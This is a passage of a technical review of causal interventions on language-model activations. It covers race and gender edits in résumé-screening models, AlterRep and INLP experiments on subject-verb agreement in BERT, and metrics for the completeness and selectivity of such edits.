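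Dividing by σ has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. It usually turns u away from the line between the two averages, which is the direction mean projection uses. For example, if the averages differ by (2, 2) and σ is (1, 2), then u is parallel to (2, 1), and the averages still differ by (−0.4, 0.8) after the edit. Unlike LEACE, the edit therefore does not guarantee equal averages, and a linear probe might still detect race or gender.

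### Gaps and side effects after the edit

The table shows gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. Positive numbers mean a bias towards Black or female applicants, and negative numbers mean a bias towards White or male applicants.

| Model | Race, simple prompt | Race, Meta details | Race, after edit | Gender, Meta details | Gender, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
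| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

The edit nearly eliminated the race gaps. It also worked when the prompt included details about General Motors and the top-10-percent instruction, reducing average race gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points to 0.6 or less. The directions carried over from short invented scenarios to real résumés, even though Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt to edit race information in two small models had generalised poorly to new prompt formats.

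The averages somewhat overstate how much the edit reduced gender gaps. Before the edit, nearly all the gaps favoured women, but afterwards some favoured men, so they partly cancelled out. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another. The typical size of that model's gender gap, regardless of direction, fell only slightly, from 2.6 to 2.3 points.

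In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership in a college's alumni group. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are predominantly White. All four models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, by 2.3 to 7.6 points on average. After the edit, the average gaps ranged from 1.0 point in favour of these applicants to 2.1 points against them. The colleges also differ in prestige, so the original gaps may not be entirely due to race. Karvonen and Marks argue that the gaps are at least partly due to race, because the edit shrank them using directions learned from other signals of race. But this argument assumes that the edit affects only race and gender.

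The next table shows how much general knowledge the models lose, as measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU, and the interview rates for the Meta prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | White applicants before | White applicants after | Black applicants before | Black applicants after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 80.7 | 79.1 |
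| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 48.3 | 66.9 | 58.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 81.2 | 86.5 | 85.1 | 86.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 33.9 | 33.2 | 45.5 | 32.7 |

In Mistral, the acceptance rate for White applicants barely changed and the rate for Black applicants fell to about the same level, as we would expect if the edit had removed an advantage for Black applicants. In Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose well above the two original rates. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in average acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but hiding race should have produced a rate between those two. So the edit must have changed something else that affects this model's decisions.

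### Did the edit work by hiding race and gender?

In mediation analysis, the original gap is the total effect of changing the name, and the gap remaining after the edit is a controlled direct effect. Since the remaining race gap is close to zero, the names seem to have influenced decisions mainly through the edited directions. But the gap would also shrink if the edit made the model less responsive to everything in a résumé.

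General disruption is an unlikely explanation for Mistral, whose 11.6-point race gap disappeared while its MMLU score fell by only 0.1 points. It is harder to rule out for Gemma-3 12B, whose average acceptance rate rose from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. If a name shifts the log odds of an interview by a fixed amount, that rise alone should have shrunk the gap by only about a tenth. But the edit might have made the model less sensitive to details in general, and testing whether it still prefers better-qualified applicants would help settle this.

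Karvonen and Marks did not compare their edit with one along random directions, the standard control in amnesic probing. They did not report whether editing gender alone leaves the race gap in place, or whether moving activations towards one group's average favours that group. They also did not train new probes on the edited activations, so a small gap could mean either that the information is gone or that the model no longer uses what remains.

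Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, ran the random-direction control in a related setting. They gave models conversations with indirect hints about a user's race, gender or age, then asked for five film recommendations. In Qwen3-8B, they found a race direction by comparing conversations with and without such hints. Their strongest edit went beyond removing the activation's component along this direction and replaced it with minus four times its original value. In conversations that also hinted at age, this edit lowered the share of films associated with the user's race by 12.8 points. The same edit along a random direction of matched length changed the share by only 0.1 points.

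The result makes a specific effect more plausible for hiring too, but the same experiment shows that an edit can have a far larger effect than editing a random direction and still have poor selectivity. In those Qwen3-8B conversations, editing the race direction also reduced age-associated recommendations by 10.4 points. Across 18 tests in three models, the targeted kind of recommendation fell significantly in seven, and the other kind stayed the same in only three of those seven. Yan, Wu and Le did not train probes on the edited activations either.

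Reducing a bias can also make a model perform worse on other tasks. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted bias directions from the activations of Llama and Qwen models to counter errors such as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an irrelevant number. Biased responses fell by 26 to 32 percent. Llama's general abilities were almost unaffected, but the edits targeting judgement biases lowered Qwen's performance by up to 19 points.

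### Hiring studies from 2026

Several later studies measured hiring gaps without repeating the edit. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked 29 models to choose between two applicants at a time for 177 occupations, with race, gender and disability stated outright. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13 percent more often than equally qualified men, and Black applicants 8 percent more often than White ones. In ten comparisons of a model with and without this training, the training made both advantages about five times as large.

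However, the direction of the gap differs between models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that it had reversed between generations of models. One of the 14 models they audited still favoured names typical of White applicants, and also favoured men's names. An edit that moves both groups to a midpoint should work in either case, since it does not depend on which group the model favours.

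*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) tested three smaller models on a modified version of the task with 111 résumés, and found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups. It then tested a direction for expertise in the models' activations, found by comparing statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with statements by beginners. Pushing activations towards "expert" raised Gemma-2 2B's hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8 percent. In Llama-3 8B, pushing away from "expert" lowered the rate from 95.3 to 41.2 percent. Yet the applicants Llama-3 8B rejected often scored higher on the expertise direction than those it accepted.

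The Llama result illustrates why nudging a model is weak evidence about how it decides on its own. Karvonen and Marks provide better evidence on this point, because they started from a gap that existed without any intervention and showed that their edit closed it.

Closing that gap does not make a screening system fair. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* warns that a sensitive attribute can be entangled with information the task requires, and that incomplete removal can give a false sense of protection. The edit also covers only the attributes researchers choose. Wang and colleagues found that instruction-trained models selected applicants who reported a disability 6 percent less often than otherwise identical applicants. Karvonen and Marks did not test for this disability gap, and their race and gender directions were not designed to close it.

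## Reversing a grammatical property: relative clauses and number in BERT

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues gave a property the wrong value so they could predict which mistakes BERT would make if it used that property. Amnesic probing instead removes a property, and the hiring study set one to a neutral value.

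A relative clause modifies a noun. In *The skater the officers love is happy*, the clause *the officers love* modifies *skater*. The main verb, *is*, falls outside the clause and agrees with *skater*, while the verb inside it, *love*, agrees with *officers*. In this sentence, a model could choose *is* over *are* by identifying where the clause ends, as the rules of grammar require, or by matching the verb to the first noun. The experiment tests whether BERT uses its encoding of the clause boundary.

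### How AlterRep works

The method, AlterRep, starts with INLP, the repeated projection from amnesic probing, but uses the directions INLP finds instead of only deleting them. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell words inside a relative clause from words outside one. For example, *book* is inside a relative clause in *My cousin that liked the book hated movies* but not in *My cousin liked the book and hated movies*. They generated 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause. They put all the verbs in the past tense, which rarely shows number in English, so that the classifiers would not pick up agreement instead.

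For each clause type, INLP supplied eight directions at right angles to each other. If each direction wᵢ has length 1, an activation splits into two parts:

h = h_N + Σ (wᵢ·h)wᵢ

The sum is the part that the eight classifiers read, and h_N is everything else. AlterRep leaves h_N alone and puts the readable part on the chosen side of every classifier's boundary:

h_inside = h_N + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

h_outside = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

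The vertical bars make each product positive, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose there is only one direction, w = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is h = (1, −2). Then w·h is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the classifier places the word outside a relative clause. The readable part is (−0.6, −0.8), which leaves h_N = (1.6, −1.2).

| Edit | New activation | w·h |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −2) | −1 |
| Removal (α = 0) | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |
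| Inside, α = 1 | (2.2, −0.4) | 1 |
| Inside, α = 4 | (4, 2) | 4 |
| Outside, α = 4 | (−0.8, −4.4) | −4 |

With α = 1, the new activation is a mirror image of the original. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4, which puts it four times as far from the boundary as the original. They prove that all eight classifiers then give the intended answer. Because h_N and the other seven directions contribute nothing, the dot product of wᵢ with h_inside is α|wᵢ·h|, which is positive. The proof assumes that every boundary passes through the origin. It also covers only the classifiers used to make the edit, so how fully AlterRep changes a property has to be measured separately.

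### Predictions and results

In each test sentence, the researchers masked the main verb and edited its activation at one layer. They then let the remaining layers run and compared the probabilities of *is* and *are*:

error = p(wrong verb) / (p(wrong verb) + p(right verb))

They made three predictions about a model that follows English grammar. First, when the noun inside the clause is an attractor, the "inside" edit should raise the error and the "outside" edit should lower it. Second, neither edit should affect the error if both nouns have the same number or if the sentence has no relative clause. Third, if BERT has a general notion of a relative clause, directions learned from one type of clause should work on the others.

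The table gives the largest changes in the 12-layer BERT model, in percentage points. Before any edit, the average error in sentences with attractors was 8 percent.

| Test sentences | Edit | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause with attractor | Inside | Rise | +14 (layer 7) |
| Relative clause with attractor | Outside | Fall | −2 (layer 6), error bars overlap |
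| The same, but only where BERT preferred the wrong verb | Outside | Fall | −16 (layer 6) |
| No attractor, or no relative clause | Either | None | None significant |
| Relative clause with attractor, directions from other clause types | Either | As in the first two rows | Similar but smaller |

The "inside" edit raised the error when applied in layers 5 to 8. The "outside" edit had little room to help, because BERT already got the verb right in 95 percent of cases. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore looked separately at the sentences BERT got wrong, and the edit corrected up to 30 percent of them.

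They repeated the procedure with ten random sets of directions. The error sometimes changed slightly, but the changes did not follow the predicted pattern.

BERT-large gave similar results in layers 12 to 17 of 24. Three smaller versions showed the predicted rise in one or two layers each, although random edits also had more effect on them. In the smallest, which has two layers, the predicted effect was no larger than that of random edits.

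In every layer above the word embeddings, a probe could classify words as inside or outside a relative clause with more than 90 percent accuracy, but only edits in the middle layers had the predicted effect. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in Pythia-70m, a small Transformer. One feature of its activations tracks the number of the noun in an embedded clause, but the model does not use that feature for agreement across object relative clauses, such as *the officers love*.

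The transfer between clause types suggests that BERT's encoding is partly general and partly specific to each type. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) looked for similar sharing in another feature of these clauses, the missing object of a verb such as *love*. They trained a direction on one construction and used it to swap information in others, including questions and clefts (*It was the boy that the man liked*). In Pythia models, the directions generally transferred well, but those from relative clauses transferred less.

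Directions learned from template sentences may also fit the templates too closely. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) found that trained directions gave unstable results when the vocabulary changed. Simply swapping activations gave consistent results and identified the same few attention heads for relative clauses as for six other constructions. AlterRep also learns its directions from templates, so its success across clause types is reassuring.

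### Why a predicted direction is stronger evidence than a loss

Damage to a model usually makes its choice between two verbs less certain, which moves the error towards 50 percent. Such damage could explain the 14-point rise, since the error started at 8 percent. It would also lower the error in sentences where BERT preferred the wrong verb, because there the error starts above 50 percent. Neither result alone therefore shows that the edit did more than make BERT less certain.

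The whole pattern is much harder to explain as damage. A blurring edit should also have raised the error in sentences without attractors, but that error did not rise. The "outside" edit is also large, moving the activation three units along w in the worked example, compared with five for the "inside" edit. If size were the problem, the "outside" edit should also have caused more errors in ordinary sentences, but the error stayed the same or fell slightly.

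*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a theory on which an activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the system uses that information to succeed at a task, and the system can misrepresent the feature. Some of BERT's mistakes are relevant to the third condition. They disappeared when the edit marked the verb as outside the clause, which suggests that BERT had misrepresented the clause boundary.

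Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, ran a stronger test on the same sentences. Instead of the clause boundary, they reversed the subject's number, which determines the correct verb form. They point out that if accuracy falls from nearly 100 percent to about 50, the edit may only have erased number, because a model without any information about number would still be right about half the time. If accuracy falls to nearly 0, the model must be using the opposite number.

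Editing every word's activation at layer 8 reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.7 percent to 15.4 percent. Editing only the subject's activation reduced it to 57.5 percent. At layer 12, editing the masked verb's activation with directions learned at the verb's position reduced accuracy to 7.6 percent. The results were similar in 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting weights.

Hao and Linzen conclude that a linear encoding of number fully determines BERT's choice of verb. They contrast this with the much smaller effects that Ravfogel and colleagues found, but the comparison is uneven because a false clause boundary affects the verb only indirectly. "Determines" is also a strong word, since the edit multiplies the encoding of number by −4, the strongest setting they tried. A signal that strong might override other information that matters in ordinary sentences. The experiment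 does show that BERT's choice follows the directions that encode number when their value is reversed, which removing them could not establish.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that shifting the last word's activation along one axis also reversed agreement in models ranging from GPT-2 to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The edit applies only when the model already gives enough probability to *is*, *are*, *was* or *were*, which limits its effect on other predictions.

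### Following number from the subject to the verb

Lasri and colleagues showed that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number by removing that encoding. They also tested where in the network it matters, using the Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues' agreement test. At each layer, they used INLP to remove number from either the subject or the masked verb and measured the drop in BERT's agreement accuracy, in percentage points.

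| Layer | Loss after removal at the subject | Loss after removal at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most 1 point in each of these layers. BERT depends on the grammatical number stored at the subject in the early layers and at the verb in the last three. At layer 8, removing it at either position does almost no harm, presumably because other words also carry the information or because each position can make up for the loss of the other.

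To find how number information reaches the verb, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention over ranges of layers. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when the masked verb could not attend to the subject, and by up to 40 when no word could. Much of the information must therefore reach the verb through other words. Hao and Linzen found a related effect in sentences such as *The author that admires the teachers is happy*, where *admires* also reveals the subject's number. Editing the subject, either alone or together with *admires*, had no effect.

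These results may explain why the clause boundary matters only in layers 5 to 8, which are roughly the layers where number information moves towards the verb. An edit that wrongly places the verb inside the relative clause could make BERT take the number from the wrong noun. By layer 9, most of the number information has left the subject, so changing the boundary comes too late. If so, the lack of an effect in later layers does not mean that BERT never used the boundary.

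BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs, and the difference varies by layer. In the first six layers, the probe directions for nouns and visible verbs are roughly opposite, and in later layers they are mostly at right angles. In the lowest layers, a probe trained on verbs systematically predicts the wrong number for nouns. Lasri and colleagues suggest that this is because some words, such as *hit*, are singular as nouns and plural as verbs.

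To test whether BERT uses separate encodings, they removed the verb directions from the subject and the noun directions from the masked verb. Neither removal did noticeable harm. This is a more demanding control than removing random directions, because both sets encode number somewhere in BERT. The result also raises a problem for AlterRep. Its classifiers learned the clause boundary from many kinds of visible words, but its edit changes a masked verb. If BERT encodes the boundary differently at masked positions in some layers, AlterRep would have missed that encoding there.

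### Mediation analysis of agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method that Vig and colleagues had used for gender bias. They changed the subject's number, for example from *author* to *authors*, and measured how the ratio of the two verb forms' probabilities changed. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures, and tested five sizes of GPT-2 as well as Transformer-XL and XLNet.

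If a model prefers the correct verb by a factor of a after a singular subject and b after a plural one, the total effect is ab − 1. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000, which means a preference for the correct verb by a factor of roughly 30 to 70 if a and b are equal. Attractors between the subject and verb lowered the effect. Adverbs raised it, perhaps because they signal that a verb is coming. Larger models did not have consistently larger effects.

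Finlayson and colleagues then swapped one neuron at a time and averaged the indirect effects of the strongest 5 percent in each layer. When the verb directly followed the subject, the effects grew towards the top of GPT-2. When even one adverb came between them, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Transformer-XL showed the same contrast, but in XLNet the effects fell to zero for every structure. They conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for agreement and XLNet has only one.

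The contrast may have a simpler explanation. An effect of zero in the last layer suggests that they swapped neurons at the subject's position, as Vig and colleagues had done with the profession word. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the last position of the prompt. The subject's top-layer neurons therefore feed directly into the prediction when the subject comes last, but can't affect it when an adverb follows, because no later layer remains to carry their information to the last position. XLNet predicts a word from a separate placeholder, so the subject is never in the predicting position. The patterns could therefore arise even if all three models handled agreement in the same way throughout.

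The overlap between neurons is better evidence about shared mechanisms. In layer 21 of the 24-layer GPT-2, grammatically similar structures tended to share more of their strongest neurons, although the researchers chose this layer because it best fitted their expectations. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) found related overlap in seven models, six of them newer. The units most responsive to one kind of agreement, such as *this book* or *she saw herself*, overlapped by 15 to 23 percent with those for other kinds, compared with 6 to 8 percent for phenomena unrelated to agreement. Across 67 grammatical phenomena, setting the most responsive 1 percent of units to zero reduced accuracy by an average of 7.61 percent, while doing the same to random units reduced it by 1.68 percent. The average loss varied between models,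 from 0.76 percent in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 percent in a Gemma model.

Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent effects for attention heads, whereas Lasri and colleagues caused large losses by blocking attention. These results are compatible if Finlayson and colleagues, like Vig and colleagues, swapped only attention weights. A head can attend equally to a singular or a plural subject, and the subject's grammatical number is in the information the head copies from it.

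The methods' results agree that number matters first at the subject and later elsewhere, and that models reuse some of the same mechanisms across sentence structures. Swaps in GPT-2 and both removal and reversal in BERT support the first finding, so it doesn't depend on the flaws of any one method.

### Activations that match no possible sentence

In *The skater the officers love [MASK] happy*, the masked verb cannot be inside the relative clause, but the "inside" edit makes its activation encode that it is. Because h_N and the other words' activations still reflect the real sentence, BERT may never have produced such a combination. With α = 4, the readable part may also be far larger than in any real text. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that a large α could take activations too far from their usual range. At α = 8, and to a lesser degree at α = 6, errors also rose in the control sentences,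 though much less than in sentences with attractors.

This problem affects most interventions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate it with activations that fill a circle of radius r around zero. Taking the first number from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle. Swapping only some of the numbers between two real activations can therefore create one the model would not produce itself. Grant and colleagues also measured how far activations depart from natural ones in real models under three common methods.

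An unusual activation is often harmless, as when the unusual part does not affect later layers. But it can also produce the predicted result for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three units that classifies an input as A when their total is positive. Real examples of class A activate the first or second unit. Adding the difference between the class averages to one example of class B changes the output to A, as predicted, but only by activating the third unit. The experiment appears to confirm that the network uses this direction to recognise class A, even though the output changed through a unit that no real example activates.

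The random control rules out the simplest version of the objection, that any edit to eight directions would produce the same errors. It does not show that the targeted edit works through BERT's normal processing, because the targeted edit could activate a route that BERT does not normally use and that a random edit may never activate. The random edits may also have been smaller than the targeted ones, as in amnesic probing. A closer control would learn its directions in the same way, but from meaningless labels. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which covers fifteen languages, uses random labels to measure how specific its interventions are.

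A test that compares only *is* and *are* can also miss general damage to BERT's predictions. Hao and Linzen edited the representations of words other than nouns and verbs and measured how well BERT predicted those words. Editing along their number directions did not affect perplexity, but editing along eight random directions increased it by a factor of 52.8.

Another response is to change the text instead of the activation. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) changes the number or gender of a noun in real sentences and adjusts the rest of the sentence to match, so every activation comes from readable text. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) starts with an edited activation and finds text that corresponds to it. Changing the text works well for number, because nouns like *skater* have plural forms. It can't replace AlterRep for the clause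 boundary, since moving the verb into the relative clause would require a different sentence. For such properties, researchers can at least check whether the effect persists with weaker edits. Ravfogel and colleagues found similar trends at other values of α, which makes it less likely that their result depends on an extreme activation.

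## Measuring whether an intervention changes only what it should

Removing random directions shows how much general damage an edit might do, but not how fully a targeted edit changed the intended property or what else it changed. An edit guided by a probe can change the property only partly and also change other features, because the probe may rely on features that tend to occur with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on such features even when it could be perfectly accurate without them.

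### Why probes pick up correlated features

Their proof assumes conditions that favour the probe. The property and the correlated features occupy separate parts of the activation, and the property's part alone is enough to classify every example correctly. Removing a property can still go wrong under these conditions. Suppose a researcher wants to remove gender from an activation with two numbers. The first is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and the second is positive for men and negative for women.

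| Person | Original | After INLP's first projection | After mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| Female surgeon | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1, 0) |

A probe that uses only the second number classifies all four people correctly. The male surgeon and the female nurse are closest to its boundary, at a distance of 1, and for both, profession points to the same answer as gender. A probe with w = (1, 1), which gives profession as much weight as gender, puts all four people at a distance of 1.41. A support vector machine maximizes the distance to the closest examples, so training one produces this second probe. A logistic probe approaches the same direction if training on perfectly separable examples continues long enough.

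The general proof works the same way. It starts with a probe that uses only the property's own features and tilts it slightly towards the correlated ones. If the correlated features point to the right answer for every example closest to the boundary, the tilt moves all of these examples further away. The other examples start further from the boundary, so a small enough tilt keeps them outside the original gap. The probe with the widest gap therefore always uses the correlated features, although they don't make it more accurate.

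INLP then deletes the wrong direction. In the table, the first projection erases everything about the male surgeon and the female nurse, including their professions, but the activations for the other two people still differ by gender. A second projection would turn all four activations into (0, 0). Kumar and colleagues prove that later projections can't repair the damage from the first, and that each one normally makes the activations shorter, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

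Mean projection works in this example because men and women have the same average value for profession. If male surgeons and female nurses were three times as common as the other two groups, the difference between the class means would be (1, 3), and mean projection would delete part of the profession feature too. LEACE can't fully avoid this either. Its guarantee requires equal class means in every direction, so it has to remove whatever in the profession feature predicts gender.

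### Removing a property from classifiers that never used it

To test INLP in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained each classifier only on examples with the same value of the property INLP would remove, so that property could not help the classifier learn its task. They then froze the classifier and applied INLP to its input activations. A perfect removal method should have left the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

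| Task | Property removed | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Find number words such as *fifteen* in artificial sentences | Sentence length | 50 percent (guessing) |
| Decide whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words such as *never* | Guessing |
| Decide whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Below 60 percent |
| Decide whether a tweet is positive | Author's race | Below 60 percent |

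The researchers varied how often the task label and the property agreed in the data they gave to INLP, starting at half of the examples, which means no correlation. Stronger correlation made accuracy fall faster. The results for the three real datasets hold at every level except no correlation. Accuracy on the artificial task collapsed even without correlation, which suggests that twenty rounds of INLP were too many for that task.

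Stopping INLP early is not a safe solution. When the labels agreed in 80 percent of the artificial examples, accuracy began to drop in the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP. The projections had mixed length into the features that the classifier used.

Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains a model to do its task while making a probe fail. They measured how much the resulting classifier relied on the unwanted property with a spuriousness score:

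score = |1 − A / A_clean|

Here A is the classifier's accuracy on examples that break the usual correlation, such as contradictions without negation words, and A_clean is the accuracy of a classifier that does not use the property. If A is 60 percent and A_clean is 90 percent, the score is 0.33. Adversarial removal lowered the score for negation words but left it well above zero, and did not significantly change it for the tweets. On one task, it made a clean classifier start to use the property.

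Elazar and colleagues do not treat a loss of accuracy as sufficient evidence that a model uses a property. They add a gold-label control meant to catch damage to other features, so Kumar and colleagues are too quick to conclude that amnesic probing will wrongly report such use. But the control is least effective when the property correlates most strongly with the correct answer. If the two agree 80 percent of the time, a retrained output step can reach 80 percent accuracy from the property's gold label alone. Accuracy would then largely recover, and the damage to other features would look like the loss of the property.

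### Does the criticism apply to a frozen language model?

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) accept that these problems can occur but question how much they matter for causal probing. They use this term for experiments that edit a property a probe has found and measure the effect on the model's output. They argue that the earlier studies tested whether a model could be fine-tuned to use a property after its removal, whereas causal probing tests whether a model already uses it. They also point out that those studies covered only linear removal, not nonlinear or counterfactual interventions.

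The objection about fine-tuning does not fit Kumar and colleagues' main experiment well, since they kept the classifier frozen while INLP changed its input. But they had trained that classifier for one narrow task, on data they selected to make it ignore the property. A language model that learned agreement from ordinary text might store number and its correlates differently. The other objection is stronger, because the proof about INLP has little bearing on a counterfactual intervention such as AlterRep. AlterRep starts from the same probes but moves activations instead of repeatedly shrinking them.

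### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues measure both kinds of failure. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the property it targets, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. They estimate both with validation probes, which are not used in the intervention. Each probe computes a probability for each value of a property from an activation, both before and after the intervention.

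To compare two sets of probabilities, P and Q, they use the total variation distance δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. For a counterfactual intervention, the goal is a probability of 1 for the new value, so:

completeness = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal)

If an edit should turn singular into plural and the validation probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For removal, the goal is equal probabilities for all k values of the property:

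completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(P_after, P_equal)

The factor k/(k − 1) makes the scale run from 0 to 1. For a property with two values, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after removal are each 0.3 away from 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

Selectivity compares the probabilities for a different property before and after the edit:

selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m

Here m is the largest distance the probabilities could have moved. Suppose the edit targets the subject's number, and the probability that the validation probe assigns to another noun being plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The distance is 0.3 and m is 0.9, so selectivity is 0.67.

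Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, averaged over the test examples:

reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but hardly any completeness. If these scores are 1 and 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.55, but their harmonic mean is only 0.18.

A completeness score of 0.5 means different things for the two kinds of intervention. In a counterfactual experiment on grammatical number, an edit would score 0.5 if it only erased number and left the probe undecided. It would also score 0.5 if it switched the number in half of the activations and left the rest unchanged, or if it made every activation plural regardless of which value the researchers wanted.

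The validation probes need different training data from the probes that guide the edits. Canby and colleagues used more than a million Wikipedia sentences from the agreement test of Linzen and colleagues. They gave 40 percent to each kind of probe and kept 20 percent for testing. The two properties are the grammatical number of the subject and the grammatical number of a noun that comes just before the verb without being its subject, such as *keys* in *the boy with the keys locks the door*.

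These properties are correlated in real text. In the test sentences with such a noun, the noun is plural about 14 percent of the time after a singular subject and about 29 percent after a plural one. A validation probe trained on such data might partly rely on one noun's number to predict the other's, which is the failure Kumar and colleagues describe. Canby and colleagues therefore trained the validation probes on a subset in which the two nouns' numbers are independent. They left the correlation in the data for the other probes because researchers often can't avoid it. In the final layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number with 97.3 percent accuracy and the other noun's with 94.4 percent.

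### Nonlinear edits guided by a gradient

The study compares six methods. INLP removes number by repeated projection, and AlterRep reverses it along the directions INLP finds. RLACE also removes number by projection, but it optimizes the projection to worsen a linear classifier's predictions as much as possible while training the classifier to improve them.

The remaining three methods, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, come from research on small changes that fool image classifiers. They use an MLP probe, so they can follow patterns that no single direction captures. FGSM calculates the gradient g of the probe's penalty for the new value and changes every number in the activation by the same amount ε, in whichever direction lowers the penalty:

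h_new = h − ε · sign(g)

Suppose we use the simple probe with w = (1.5, −1.0, 0.4), the new value is plural and ε is 0.1. The activation then changes by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises w·h by 0.29. With an MLP probe, the gradient depends on the activation, so the activations of two nouns may move in different directions. PGD takes 40 smaller steps and keeps every number within ε of its original value. AutoAttack combines several such methods.

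Giulianelli and colleagues had also followed a probe's gradient for a single step to correct the LSTM. Canby and colleagues chose ε by trying values from 0.005 to 5 and measuring reliability at each.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful interventions may change their target more completely but also do more collateral damage. That would make it harder to attribute a change in the model's behaviour to the target.

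### Which interventions were reliable?

The table gives each method's reliability in the final layer of five models, at the best setting for each method. Canby and colleagues tested only three methods on the two largest models.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (linear removal) | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE (linear removal) | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | not run | not run |
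| AlterRep (linear reversal) | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM (nonlinear reversal) | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD (nonlinear reversal) | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | not run | not run |
| AutoAttack (nonlinear reversal) | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | not run | not run |

In BERT, AlterRep had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. INLP did slightly less damage to the other noun's number, with a selectivity of 0.78, but its completeness was only 0.33. After INLP, the validation probe still gave one of the two values an average probability of about 0.84.

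In the version published in December 2025, Canby and colleagues conclude that nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable" than linear ones. This holds for every layer of GPT-2 and the three Pythia models. In BERT it holds only up to layer 9, and AlterRep is the most reliable method in the last three layers. The main amnesic probing experiments and the strongest reversal of number in the earlier literature took place in BERT's final layers, so a nonlinear method would apparently have been a worse choice for them than AlterRep.

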